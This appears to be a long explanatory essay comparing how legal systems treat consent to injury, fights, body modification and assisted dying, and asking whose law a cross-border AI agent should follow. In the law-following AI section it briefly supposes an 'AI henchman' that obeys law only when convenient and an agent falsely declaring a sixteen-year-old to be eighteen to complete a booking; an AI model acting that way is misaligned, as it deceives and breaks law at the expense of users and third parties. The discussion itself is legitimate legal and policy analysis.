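# Differences between legal systems in the effect of consent, and which law a globally deployed AI agent should apply

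## What does consent do in law, and why does it matter to an AI agent?

In law, consent is a person's free and informed agreement to something that another does to them or with them. Surgery, tattooing, borrowing a car and sex are normally lawful if the person concerned consents, but would otherwise be crimes or civil wrongs. No legal system gives consent this effect in every case. It is unlawful almost everywhere to kill a healthy adult friend, even with the friend's consent, and in many places an adult's consent does not make a serious injury, the sale of a drug or a bet with an unlicensed bookmaker lawful. A limit on consent is a rule under which an act stays unlawful even though the person affected agreed to it. These limits differ between countries, and between states or provinces that have their own law on the matter.

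Differences in how legal systems treat consent used to affect mainly travellers and their lawyers. They now also affect AI agents, which are software that carries out computer tasks such as bookings, payments and purchases on the instructions of a person or organisation (the principal). A single agent may serve people in dozens of countries in one afternoon, and whether it may act on someone's agreement can depend on which country's law applies.

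### Two ways in which consent works

Criminal codes give effect to consent in two ways, and the Hawaii Revised Statutes, in *Consent; general*, put both into one sentence. First, some offences include the absence of consent in their definition, so if the other person agreed, an element of the crime is missing. The official commentary gives rape as an example, and theft works similarly, because taking what the owner has freely given is not theft. Second, consent can be a defence to an act that otherwise looks like an offence, because it removes the harm that the law was meant to prevent. The commentary's example is a person who lets someone demonstrate a wrestling hold on him. Jarvis (2017), in *Are Freedom, Capacity and Agreement Always Essential Components of Consent?*, draws the same distinction in English law between consent as an element of an offence and consent as a free-standing defence,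 and finds it in property offences, violence and sexual offences.

A person can hand something over without consenting to the taking. In a 1926 Hawaii case cited in the commentary, a bank teller mistakenly paid a customer too much on a cheque. The court held that the mistake gave the customer no defence to a larceny charge, because the teller had never agreed to the taking.

Legal systems narrow the defence of consent when the act causes injury, and the outcome then depends heavily on the statute's wording. *Consent* (2024), in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, allows the defence if the harm is not serious, if it is a foreseeable hazard of a joint activity that the law does not forbid, or if the consent establishes a separate justification. *Consent* (2010), in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, starts with the same general rule, but its clause on injury has no exception for minor harm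 and covers joint activities only if they are lawful athletic contests or competitive sports. Two friends who agree to trade punches and are only bruised can therefore cite an exception for minor harm in New Jersey that Pennsylvania's code does not contain.

Saylor Academy's *Consent*, a chapter of an open American textbook, describes the consent defence as narrow in most of the United States, covering sexual conduct, sporting injuries and crimes that cause neither death nor serious injury. In England, according to Bansal and Elliott, consent is no defence to causing bodily injury unless the injury falls within a recognised lawful activity. They take this rule from the House of Lords' decision in R v Brown.

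### When agreement counts

Agreement has legal effect only under certain conditions. For sexual offences, English statute requires that a person "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice". Under *Ineffective consent* in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, consent fails if the person had no legal authority to give it, or if youth, mental disorder or intoxication left them plainly unable to judge what they were agreeing to. It also fails if force, duress or deception produced it, or if the offence exists to protect people like the one consenting from their own imprudent agreement.

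Capacity to consent depends on a person's condition at the time, so an adult can lose it temporarily by drinking. The age of consent is usually fixed, and courts do not consider how mature a particular fifteen-year-old was. What the accused knew may still matter. Hawaii courts had earlier convicted men of sexual offences with under-age girls regardless of what the men believed about the girls' ages. According to the commentary on Hawaii's 1972 code, the code changed this by requiring the prosecution to show that the accused was at least reckless about the girl's age, or negligent where the statute specified negligence.

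Pressure can make consent ineffective even without a threat. A Hawaii appeal court held in 1997 that a prisoner's consent to sex with a prison employee was ineffective because of the relationship between the two.

Courts have had the most trouble with the condition that consent be informed. In R v Linekar (1995), the English Court of Appeal quashed the rape conviction of a man who had never meant to pay the prostitute he hired, because he had lied only about payment and she knew what act she was agreeing to. In R v Tabassum (2000), the same court upheld the conviction of a man who had let three women believe he had medical training before he examined their breasts. They had agreed to a medical examination, and this was not one. The women in both cases would have refused had they known the truth, but only the lie about medical training invalidated consent in law.

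A person must also be able to withdraw consent. Maryland's highest court has held that a person may withdraw sexual consent after giving it, and that continuing after withdrawal is rape. In R v Stein (2007), a man died during sexual activity he had agreed to, and the court disregarded his consent because he had no way to communicate a change of mind. The Law Commission's *Consent in the criminal law* notes that Canada's Supreme Court requires affirmatively communicated consent to each sexual act.

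The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls the English law of consent "unsettled, incoherent, and unpredictable". It published two consultation papers in the 1990s but no final report, and it has promised to begin a new review when resources allow. Even an agent that knew English law applied would sometimes find no settled answer.

### Three kinds of limit

Some limits concern who may consent, as with the children and prisoners in the cases above. Others concern what anyone may consent to. Even a competent, informed and sober adult cannot authorise his own murder. The law can also limit who may act on the consent. A patient can agree to an operation by a surgeon, and a gambler to a bet with a licensed casino, but an unqualified or unlicensed person who acts on the same agreement is liable.

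This last kind of limit often lies outside the law of assault. In R v Richardson (1998), a dentist kept treating patients after losing the right to practise. The Court of Appeal held that the patients' consent still defeated the charge of assault because they knew who was treating them. Her breach of professional rules was a separate matter. The point has some relevance to an AI agent because it holds no medical registration or gambling licence, and its user cannot supply one by consenting.

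Laws that limit consent mostly punish the person who acts, not the person who consents. When a law disregards a child's agreement, for example, it punishes the adult. Drug and gambling laws are the main exception, since many of them also punish the buyer or the player. An AI agent that carries out a request, and the company that runs it, are therefore often on the side of the transaction with more legal risk.

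### Why the law limits consent at all

The law disregards consent for some offences because the conduct also affects the public. English judges held in R v Coney (1882) that two prize fighters could not make their bout lawful by agreeing to it, partly because such fights disturbed the peace. Licensing rules for drugs and betting have a similar basis, since the trade may harm others even when the buyer is content. Writers on criminal law usually divide the other reasons for disregarding consent into liberal, paternalist and moralist ones.

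The liberal view goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. On this view, the law may limit consent to protect third parties or to ensure that the agreement was real. Paternalists would also protect competent adults from their own choices. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher in Mill's tradition, accepted such protection in *Harm to Self* (1986) only where the choice was not truly voluntary. Legal moralism, as Feinberg describes it in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, would let the law forbid acts because they are inherently immoral, even when they neither harm nor offend anyone who did not consent.

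The best-known moralist argument starts from the law of consent. In *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture he gave while a judge in England, Devlin (1959) pointed out that a victim's consent is no defence to murder, and that a victim cannot stop a prosecution by forgiving the offender. He reasoned that if the criminal law existed to protect individuals, a person could decline its protection. He also argued that public danger could not explain the rule, since a man who kills only at his victim's request does not threaten anyone else. Devlin concluded that such a killing is an offence against society and its moral principles, in this case the sanctity of life. He added that a law confined to order, decency and the protection of citizens would have to give up the crimes of euthanasia, suicide, duelling, abortion and incest between brother and sister.

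England stopped punishing suicide in 1961 and permitted abortion on certain grounds in 1967, but the rule that nobody can consent to his own murder survived both changes. H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's chief opponent, replied that paternalism explains this rule just as well as morality does. That seems right, because Devlin's argument from elimination works only if every other explanation has been ruled out, and he had not addressed paternalism. Devlin also claimed that a society which lets its shared morality decay risks falling apart, so it may suppress vice as it suppresses treason. *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* treats Hart's criticism of that comparison as effective. Scholars have not abandoned Devlin, though. According to *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought he had the better argument, and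 Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, writes of a recent revival of legal moralism.

For an agent that works across borders, the reason behind a limit on consent affects whether it makes sense to apply that limit in other countries. A rule against coerced or uninformed agreement protects the same interest in Lagos as in Lima. A moralist rule is local by its own logic. Devlin's example was monogamy. He argued that every society has to decide whether a man may take more than one wife, and that a non-Christian in England is bound by the Christian answer because he has chosen to live in that society. An agent has users in many societies and does not itself live in any of them.

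### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be too damaging to its principal, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) define a law-following agent as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Consent can matter in both cases. A user may ask for something that no agreement can make lawful. Or the user may ask for an ordinary family holiday, and the quickest way to complete the booking may be to declare that a sixteen-year-old is eighteen.

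O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that AI agents obey every law perfectly. They rank the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law above niche rules, and accept that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. They think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when private agents should face the same requirement. Disputes about consent are hard to place in their ranking of laws. Assisted dying lies at the edge of homicide law, which is at the core of criminal law, while a poker site's licence conditions are about as niche as jaywalking, the article's example of a rule that matters less.

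The article proposes a new status for AI agents, without claiming that they are legal persons. As "legal actors", they would have duties but not necessarily rights. Legislatures have not generally created such a status, and for now the law addresses the people and companies behind the agent. Deciding whether an agent itself would break the law therefore requires a comparison with a human. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an earlier web version of the article, treats an agent as violating the law if a human who took similar actions would probably be violating it.

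On questions of consent, an AI agent should be compared with a human who has the same information and no licence or professional registration, unless somebody in the transaction really holds one. If a user's messages mention her sixteenth birthday next week, the right comparison is with a person who has read those messages. Under a rule like Hawaii's, that person could hardly deny having been reckless about her age. Whether software can have anything like recklessness is disputed. O'Keefe and colleagues report that most participants at the workshop favoured some form of "interpretivism" for AI systems, which assigns the mental state that best explains and predicts behaviour, though many remained sceptical of assigning AI systems any mental state.

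Some participants also feared that treating an AI agent as a legal actor would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought legal duties would be unworkable unless the agent also had some rights, such as counsel and appeal, and the workshop report concedes this. Neither criticism rules out comparing an agent to a human, because the comparison can guide the agent's design without giving it any legal status.

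### Informing, helping and acting

The result of the comparison depends on how much the agent does. It may give a user information, such as which countries allow an activity. It may help with something another person will do, by comparing prices or arranging the journey. Or it may itself take the step that the law regulates, such as placing the bet, paying for the drug or publishing the image.

Legal systems generally distinguish between committing an offence, helping someone commit it and providing information about it. The person who commits the offence is the obvious defendant. Someone who knowingly helps is often liable too, but usually only if the help was closely enough connected with the offence and the helper had the required intention or knowledge. Information has the widest protection, especially in the United States. The web version of *Law-Following AI* raises, but does not answer,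 the question of whether the First Amendment would permit a an on agents' advising about lawbreaking, on the theory that such advice is conspiracy or incitement. The published article drops this question from its list. It concentrates on actions, on the ground that agents threaten a wider range of interests than systems that only produce text or pictures. The distinction between actions and content is less helpful for sexual images, because producing them can itself be an offence.

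An AI agent could commit a crime by assisting a user who commits none. In the England that Devlin described, prostitution was not an offence. Yet the Wolfenden Committee, whose 1957 report he was answering, wanted to punish men who lived on the earnings of homosexual prostitutes, even though it had also said that private morality was "not the law's business". Civil courts would not enforce the lease of a house let for immoral purposes. A legal system can leave the consenting parties alone and still prosecute, or refuse to assist, those who make the arrangements, as AI agents often do.

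### Which laws, and whose

O'Keefe and colleagues end with a research agenda of ten questions, none of which is about which country's law an agent should follow. The second is which laws an agent should have to follow, but they discuss it in terms of how important the laws are, from murder to jaywalking. The fourth, on how an agent should judge whether an act is illegal, is related. One answer they consider is that the agent should predict how a court would rule. They compare this with the "Erie guess", in which an American federal court that must apply a state's law predicts what the state's highest court would decide. But a federal court makes that guess after it has settled which state's law applies, and a worldwide agent would still have to settle which country's law applies.

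One of the thirteen questions in the web version's longer agenda is how to keep authoritarian governments from using law-following agents for repression. This reflects the fact that obedience to law is worth more under some governments than others, but it doesn't address what an agent should do when the laws of two democracies conflict. The 2026 workshop report notes that tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction they were written for, and it lists open questions about scope and design, but it also doesn't address whose law should govern.

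The gap is understandable because the article is mainly about American government. The main source of an agent's legal duties is hardly in doubt when it works for a federal agency, but it is often unclear when the agent is on a private person's phone. A survey by Kolt, Caputo and others does set out options for choosing a legal system.

Suppose two adults, one in London and one in Tokyo, ask the same agent to book them a seat in Saturday's online poker tournament and pay the entry fee. Both are sober, know the odds, and can cancel until Saturday morning. The tournament operator holds a British licence, and the agent may be running on a server in neither country. The booking is an ordinary purchase in London, but the player in Tokyo would be committing a crime by taking the seat, because Japan's Penal Code punishes gambling and the police apply it to people who play on foreign sites from inside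 the country.

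## When can a person lawfully agree to be injured?

Nearly all legal systems allow a surgeon to operate on a willing patient and a boxer to hit a willing opponent. For cases between a boxing match and a killing, judges in different countries use different tests to decide whether consent makes the injury lawful. English judges look at how serious the harm is and whether it happened during an accepted activity. Scottish judges look at what the attacker intended, German judges look mainly at the danger to life, and Japanese judges consider several factors, including the purpose of the consent.

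### The English threshold

English law lets people consent to common assault, such as a push or a light slap, but normally not to "actual bodily harm". In R v Donovan (1934), a case about a man who beat a seventeen-year-old girl for sexual pleasure, the court defined such harm as any hurt that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling". The injury need not be permanent, so bruises can be enough.

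The threshold used to be much higher. People could consent to any injury except a maim, which left a man less able to fight and so deprived the King of a soldier. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who wrote a digest of the criminal law, still took this view, but the judges in Donovan considered it out of date. The Court of Appeal confirmed the lower threshold in 1981, in a case about two men who had a fist fight in the street to settle a quarrel. It held that people should not cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason", in public or in private, so most fights are unlawful even if both sides agree to them.

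Surgery, properly conducted sport, tattooing, ear-piercing and ritual circumcision count as good reasons. The leading case on the limits of this list concerned sex.

### R v Brown

In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, dismissed by three votes to two the appeals of five men convicted of wounding or causing actual bodily harm to other men who had consented. The five belonged to a group who had inflicted pain on one another for sexual pleasure for about ten years, sometimes drawing blood. They had code words for stopping, and nobody suffered permanent injury or complained to the police. Police found the group's home videos, which were made for members and not for sale, while investigating something else. The men pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence to these offences.

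Lord Templeman read the earlier cases as allowing consent to bodily harm only during particular lawful activities. The men therefore needed a new exception, which he treated as a question of policy. He refused it partly because the participants could not predict how bad the injuries would be, and partly because some of them were youths whose consent he thought "dubious or worthless". He also distinguished violence that is incidental to an activity from violence inflicted for the sake of cruelty. He rejected counsel's argument that people may do as they please with their own bodies, answering that the drug laws already restrict this and that these men had in any case injured other people's bodies.

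Lord Jauncey's reasons were more practical. If consent were a defence to some injuries above common assault but not to others, judges would have to give juries very complicated directions. He also thought potential harm was as relevant as actual harm, because other groups might be less careful and blood could transmit HIV. Lord Lowry added that it is easier to tell a significant injury from a slight one than to grade significant injuries.

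In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal summarised the two dissents in *R v Brown*. Lord Mustill thought that the case belonged to the law of sexual relations, not the law of violence, and that the prosecution had shown no sufficient reason for the criminal law to interfere in private morality. Lord Slynn accepted the majority's method but would have drawn the line at grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. He thought none of the injuries in the case reached that level. The Court of Appeal stressed that neither judge would have let anyone consent to really serious harm.

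Much of the disagreement arose because Lord Templeman looked for a reason to permit the conduct, while Lord Mustill looked for a reason to punish it, and neither found one. Lord Templeman's remarks about the youths give little support to his general rule, which also covers sober men of forty. If the youths' consent was not real, the court could have disregarded it on that ground alone.

Three of the men took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held unanimously in Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v United Kingdom (1997) that their convictions did not violate the right to private life. The judges doubted whether an organised group with its own equipment and video recordings was a wholly private matter, but assumed that it was. They held that each state may decide, within limits, how much physical harm to tolerate between consenting people. They found that protecting health justified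 the convictions, so they did not decide whether protecting morals also did. In K.A. and A.D. v Belgium (2005), the same court said that a state needs particularly serious reasons to punish consensual sexual practices, but upheld the convictions because the men had continued after the woman asked them to stop.

The European Convention therefore permits the English rule without requiring it. Germany and England are both parties to the Convention, and either may punish an injury that the other allows.

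### Ears, initials and tattoos

In *BM*, a registered tattooist and piercer in Wolverhampton had removed one customer's ear, removed another's nipple and split a third's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that the customers had consented, or at least that it could not disprove their consent. The defence argued that body modification was a natural extension of tattooing and that the customers' personal autonomy justified allowing it.

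The Court of Appeal disagreed. It admitted that the existing exceptions follow no clear principle, and described them as a balance that judges have struck between competing interests. It thought almost all of them either bring some social benefit or cover things that it would be unreasonable to punish. Courts should not add new ones, it said, except perhaps by close analogy, because a criminal trial is a poor place to settle contested policy questions. The procedures in the case were surgery without a medical reason, performed by someone outside the rules that protect patients. The judges said the customer could lawfully have cut off his own ear, but his autonomy did not entitle him to involve another person in what would otherwise be a crime. The tattooist pleaded guilty in February 2019 and was sentenced to 40 months in prison, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting,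 ear removal and branding* (2019).

The Conversation's *Body modification when consent is not a defence* objects that the judgment leaves the status of other procedures unclear, because its reasoning extends beyond removing body parts and splitting tongues. The objection is fair, since a studio that offers a less drastic procedure has to guess whether a court would compare that procedure to a piercing or an amputation.

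The Court of Appeal reached opposite results in two cases where a man marked initials on a woman's buttocks with her consent. In *R v Wilson* (1996), a man had branded his initials on his wife with a hot knife because she wanted his name on her body and he did not know how to tattoo. The court quashed his conviction. It saw no logical difference between the branding and tattooing, and added that what a husband and wife agree to do at home is not normally a matter for the police. In *Martin Hobday v R* (2025), a girl of seventeen had begun to cut a man's initial into her buttock on the night they met, and he finished it at her request. The prosecution accepted that her consent was valid, but the court upheld his conviction. It found *Wilson* hard to justify under *Brown* and rejected any rule that marriage makes an assault lawful, though it said that consent is highly relevant to the sentence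 and to the decision whether to prosecute.

Consent can make older practices lawful even where nobody regulates them. In *Mohammad Alazawi v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal restated that people without medical training may lawfully circumcise boys for religious reasons if the parents consent. The defence conceded that some circumcisions would be so unhygienic that no parent's consent could make them lawful.

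### Section 71 and the argument about abuse

Parliament put part of the Brown rule into statute in section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021. A person who inflicts serious harm on someone cannot rely on that person's consent if the purpose was sexual gratification, whether the accused's, the victim's or anyone else's. "Serious harm" includes actual bodily harm, so it covers injuries that few people would call serious. The one exception is infection with a sexually transmitted disease, where the infected person agreed to sex knowing or believing that the partner had it. Section 71 does not change the law on fights, tattoos and other non-sexual injuries.

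Critics of Brown argue that the men should have been free to consent because they harmed nobody outside the group, and the law already lets adults damage their health by smoking, heavy drinking and professional boxing. They add that a rule against injury should apply whatever its purpose, so if the judges ruled against the men because of their purpose, they were enforcing sexual morality. The different outcome in Wilson made many people suspect that the judges minded homosexual sex more than injury, although the Court of Appeal later applied the Brown rule to a heterosexual couple in R v Emmett (1999).

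The best reply concerns evidence more than morality. In many later cases, the person claiming consent is a man accused of injuring or killing a woman, who may be dead or afraid to contradict him. *Rejecting The 'Rough Sex' Defence*, a post on the BJCL law blog, recounts that Parliament passed section 71 after a public debate about defendants who blamed a woman's death on consensual "rough sex gone wrong". An Oxford University Press update for law students (2021) reports that Jonathan Herring, an English criminal lawyer, has suggested that domestic abuse would be a more accurate name for these cases than sadomasochism. It also notes how little evidence the cases contain that the victims really agreed. If consent is irrelevant, the prosecution does not have to disprove it, and a victim does not have to give evidence about her sexual preferences.

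The rule misses the worst cases, which weakens this reply. Lancaster University's *How the law enables the use of the so-called 'rough sex defence'* describes R v Slingsby (1995), in which a woman died of an infection after a man's signet ring cut her during sex. The court distinguished Brown because the man had not meant to cause any injury. The rule therefore covers a couple who plan a few shallow cuts but may not cover a man who causes a fatal injury without intending any harm. Section 71 seems to leave this gap open because it deals with consent to the infliction of serious harm, not consent to an act that unexpectedly causes it.

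In *Reacting to Rough Sex*, Bradley (2022) accepts that sadomasochistic sex is difficult for the courts, but argues that *Brown* and the 2021 Act together fail to explain how it differs from abuse. She would educate the courts about such sex and treat restriction of breathing as a separate problem. Her criticism is convincing for the couple with the shallow cuts. *Hobday* is harder for the critics. The girl's consent was legally valid, so a court that considered only whether she had agreed would have found nothing wrong, even though there was evidence, which the jury did not hear, that she had recently been harming herself with a razor blade.

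### Fist fights in Canada and Scotland

Canada's Criminal Code defines assault as intentionally applying force to a person without that person's consent, and contains no express exception for fights. In R v Jobidon (1991), two men had agreed to fight outside a bar in Ontario. The first punch knocked one of them unconscious, the other kept hitting him for a few seconds, and he died. Five of the seven Supreme Court judges read a common-law limit into the Code. They held that consent is invalid when adults intentionally cause each other serious hurt or non-trivial bodily harm in a fist fight or brawl. They exempted sport played within its customary rules, medical treatment and the work of stunt performers. The other two judges objected to adding to a definition that Parliament had written, but would have convicted because the dead man had not agreed to be punched after he lost consciousness.

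In R v Paice (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada narrowed the rule so that consent to a fight fails only if the accused both intended and caused serious harm. Two people who agree to a fistfight and are only bruised have therefore probably committed no assault in Canada, though they would have in England.

Scottish law reaches nearly the same result as English law, but for a different reason. In Smart v HM Advocate (1975), the accused had challenged a man to a "square go", a fair fight, and the man had accepted. The High Court of Justiciary upheld the conviction because assault in Scotland is an attack with evil intent, meaning intent to injure, and the victim's consent does not change that intent. The judges explained that sport is different because a player who tackles within the rules intends to play the game, not to injure an opponent. The amount of harm therefore matters much less than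 in England. A deliberate punch is an assault despite consent even if it only causes a bruise, while a fair tackle is not an assault even if it breaks a leg.

### The American model and its variants

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adopt or adapt, presumes the opposite for small injuries. Section 2.11, the source of New Jersey's statute, makes consent a defence if the injury that the person agreed to, or that the agreed conduct threatened, "is not serious". It has the same further exceptions as New Jersey's statute for joint activities and separate justifications. The Code treats an injury as serious if it creates a substantial risk of death, causes serious and permanent disfigurement, or impairs a part of the body for a long time. It therefore permits most of what Lord Slynn would have permitted in Brown.

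Pennsylvania narrowed this text, and other states changed it in other ways. Texas allows consent to injuries that are not serious and to the known risks of a person's job, of recognised medical treatment or of a scientific experiment, but not to a beating that is a condition of joining a street gang. Iowa exempts voluntary participants in a "sport, social or other activity" that is not itself a crime, provided the activity creates no unreasonable risk of serious injury. An Iowa appeal court held in State v Collier (1985) that sadomasochistic sex was not such an activity. So the purpose of an injury can matter in America too, even under statutes that seem to be mainly about severity.

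### Good morals in Germany, and purpose in Japan

Under section 228 of the German Criminal Code, a person who injures someone with that person's consent acts unlawfully only if the act offends "good morals". The section does not list accepted activities. German courts once treated sadomasochistic injuries as immoral under this test because the motive was sexual.

The Federal Court of Justice abandoned this approach in 2004. A woman had died after her partner restricted her breathing during sex at her own urging. The judges reasoned that moral opinions about sex had become too varied to support a criminal conviction, and that a sexual purpose does not in itself make an injury immoral. Courts must first consider the gravity of the injury and the danger that comes with it. Consent is ineffective if the act, judged beforehand and in light of all the circumstances, puts the person in concrete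 danger of death. By this standard the woman's consent was ineffective, but the consent of the men in Brown would probably have been effective for most of what they did.

Danger to life has not completely replaced morals as the test for valid consent. In 2013 the same court held that two groups of young people could not validly consent to a brawl, because group fights without rules tend to escalate. Two years later it rejected consent to pre-arranged fights between football hooligans because taking part in a brawl can itself be an offence, even where no individual blow had endangered anyone's life.

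Japan's Penal Code punishes bodily injury without mentioning consent, so the courts have had to decide its effect. In the leading case, decided by the Supreme Court in 1980, accomplices had agreed to be injured in a staged car crash so that the group could claim insurance money. The court held that consent is one circumstance among several, alongside the motive for obtaining it, the means of causing the injury, the part of the body injured and the degree of harm. Because the purpose was fraud, the consent did not make the injuries lawful, even though they were minor. In 1987 a district court likewise disregarded the consent of a man who had let another cut off part of his finger as a gangland penance. The court objected both to the custom and to the crude method, which involved no medical precautions.

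### Why the tests cannot be ranked

England and Scotland are generally stricter than Germany about consent to a bruising fist fight or a shallow cut, but the order can reverse for strangulation during sex that leaves no injury. Section 70 of the Domestic Abuse Act made strangling someone a separate offence in England, but consent is a defence unless the person suffers serious harm and the accused intended it or was reckless about it. A German court would disregard the consent if the act put the partner in concrete danger of death, even if the partner was unhurt. Japan and the Model Penal Code also differ over the staged crash. Under the Code, the accomplices could validly consent to minor injuries, and prosecutors would have to charge the fraud separately.

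These systems also differ on tongue splitting by someone who is not a doctor. In England, it is clear from *BM* that consent is no defence. A consultant surgeon testified that the tongue bleeds heavily and may swell, that infection is a constant risk, and that a split tongue affects speech and eating. The Court of Appeal classed this as really serious harm, which even the dissenters in *Brown* would not have allowed. New South Wales probably reaches the same result. *The limits of personal autonomy* (Bar News, 2024) reports that in *Russell v R* (2023), an appeal by an "extreme body modification artist", the state's Court of Criminal Appeal held that nobody can consent to grievous bodily harm outside well-established exceptions.

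Under the Model Penal Code, the case would depend on whether the injury is "serious". A jury might find that a split tongue is a permanent disfigurement, or it might hesitate to call it that when the customer paid for it and is pleased with it. The exception for joint activities would not help in a state that forbids the procedure. Illinois, for example, makes it an offence for anyone except a doctor or dentist to split a tongue.

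In Germany the customer's consent would probably be effective against a charge of causing bodily injury, unless the conditions were bad enough to endanger life. The practitioner might still break the law that reserves medical treatment for licensed people, but that offence is much less serious than the English offence of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. The outcome in Japan is hard to predict. A court would weigh the harmless purpose against the drastic, lasting injury and the practitioner's lack of medical training. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2020 that tattooing is not medical practice and needs no medical licence, but splitting a tongue is much closer to surgery.

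An AI agent asked to book this procedure at a studio in Birmingham would mainly need to know whether the practitioner is a doctor. For a studio in Berlin, it would also need to know how dangerous the procedure is when that studio performs it, which the booking page is unlikely to mention. Looking up how strict each country is would therefore not be enough.

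## When can a person lawfully get help to die?

A person in Germany may lawfully help a friend end her life, but in England the same help is punishable by up to fourteen years in prison. The degree of harm decides many cases about consensual injury, but it cannot explain this difference because the result is death in both countries. Whether assisted dying is lawful depends instead on who performs the final act, who helps and, sometimes, why they help.

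### Killing, helping and stopping treatment

In killing on request, someone else performs the act that causes death. This is murder in England, but a separate, lesser offence in Germany and Japan. The maximum sentence is five years in Germany (section 216 of the Criminal Code) and seven years in Japan (article 202 of the Penal Code).

In an assisted suicide, the person who wants to die performs the final act and somebody else helps. Most countries no longer punish suicide, but many still punish the helper. England does so under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, and article 202 of Japan's Penal Code covers both helping a suicide and killing a person who consents.

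Stopping treatment is lawful in far more places than assisted dying, because a competent patient can withdraw consent to treatment even if death will follow. In 2002 an English court held that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman on a ventilator against her wishes. When a doctor stops treatment at a competent patient's request, English law treats the illness as the cause of death.

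It can be hard to distinguish killing someone from helping them die. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice acquitted a former nurse who had carried out the last physical step at her husband's request. The judges considered the couple's plan as a whole, found that the husband had stayed in control of it, and treated his death as a suicide. A court that considered only the last step would probably have convicted her.

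### Assisted dying as a medical procedure

The Netherlands, Canada, the Australian states and Oregon permit assisted dying as a medical procedure. Doctors, and in some places nurse practitioners, check whether each person meets the legal conditions. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who acts outside the procedure.

Dutch law allows a doctor to help with a suicide or to kill on request. Under an Act in force since 2002, the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that no reasonable alternative exists. An independent doctor must also see the patient, and a committee reviews each case afterwards. The patient need not be dying. The exemption covers only doctors. Dutch courts convicted Albert Heringa, who had helped his 99-year-old mother to die in 2008 after her doctor refused.

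According to Western Standard's *Critics accuse Liberals of using MAID ban to advance requests for dementia*, Canada's Criminal Code requires an applicant to have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability and to be in an advanced and irreversible decline. The applicant must also be suffering intolerably and find none of the available means of relief acceptable. Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 and extended it in 2021 to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. The 2021 law temporarily excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness.

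That exclusion expires on 17 March 2027. According to BLG's *Bill C-41* (2026), a Canadian law firm's analysis, the government's bill would make it permanent. The bill would also let people with an illness such as dementia request an assisted death in advance, before they lose the capacity to consent. CityNews' *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons and had yet to go to the Senate.

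Even if it passes, advance requests will be available only in provinces that set up their own rules. Quebec has accepted them since October 2024, ahead of the federal Code, while Alberta has refused them, according to Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*. The same signed request could therefore have legal effect in Montreal but not in Calgary.

Australian laws are narrower and cover only adults with a terminal illness whom two doctors have assessed. Schemes operate in every state and the Australian Capital Territory. The Northern Territory passed its law in August 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Northern Territory has just voted to legalise voluntary assisted dying*, the scheme will open in early 2028 to people whom doctors expect to die within 12 months. It will forbid health workers to raise assisted dying with patients, a rule that Victoria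 introduced and has since changed.

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, requires that the patient have a prognosis of six months or less to live, and lets a doctor prescribe a lethal drug but not administer it. Several American states have recently copied this model. Delaware's law took effect in January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed one in December 2025 that takes effect in September 2026, and New York's governor signed another in early 2026.

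France adopted a medical model in the summer of 2026. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* (2026) lists its conditions. The patient must be an adult, be a French citizen or long-term resident, have a serious and incurable illness that is terminal or advanced, be in unbearable physical suffering, and be able to express an informed choice until the last moment. A health worker may perform the final act only if the patient physically cannot. The law appeared in the official journal on 19 August, but doctors cannot use it until the government issues decrees. 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) gives early 2027 as the target. An agent that relied on news reports from August could wrongly tell a patient in France that help was already available.

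### Motive in Switzerland

Article 115 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to incite or assist a suicide from selfish motives, with a maximum sentence of five years. A person who helps for unselfish reasons commits no crime. The article does not mention doctors, illness or residence. Article 114 still punishes killing someone at their request, even out of compassion.

In practice the conditions are stricter than those in article 115, because a doctor normally has to prescribe the drug and must follow drug law and professional guidelines. Non-profit associations such as Dignitas make the arrangements, including for people who live abroad. Prosecutors charged the founder of Dignitas with profiting from its members' deaths, but a district court acquitted him in 2018.

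The Swiss test of motive is hard to apply to a commercial AI agent. Software has no obvious motive, so a Swiss court would probably consider the company's. A company that took a commission on each booking with an assisted-dying association would be in a worse legal position than one that charged a flat monthly subscription.

### Constitutional rights in Germany and Italy

In 2015 the German parliament made it a crime to offer help with suicide as a regular activity, even without payment. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this offence on 26 February 2020. It held that the constitution protects a right to a self-determined death, which includes the freedom to end one's life and to accept help that others offer. The right does not depend on illness, and the state may not judge whether a person's reasons are good enough. Nobody is obliged to help, and killing someone at their request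 remains a crime.

The court accepted that parliament may protect people from pressure and from decisions they have not thought through, but objected that the 2015 offence left almost no practical way to use the right. The court considers a decision free if the person can decide without being influenced by an acute mental disorder, knows the relevant facts and alternatives, is under no undue pressure, and has a lasting resolve.

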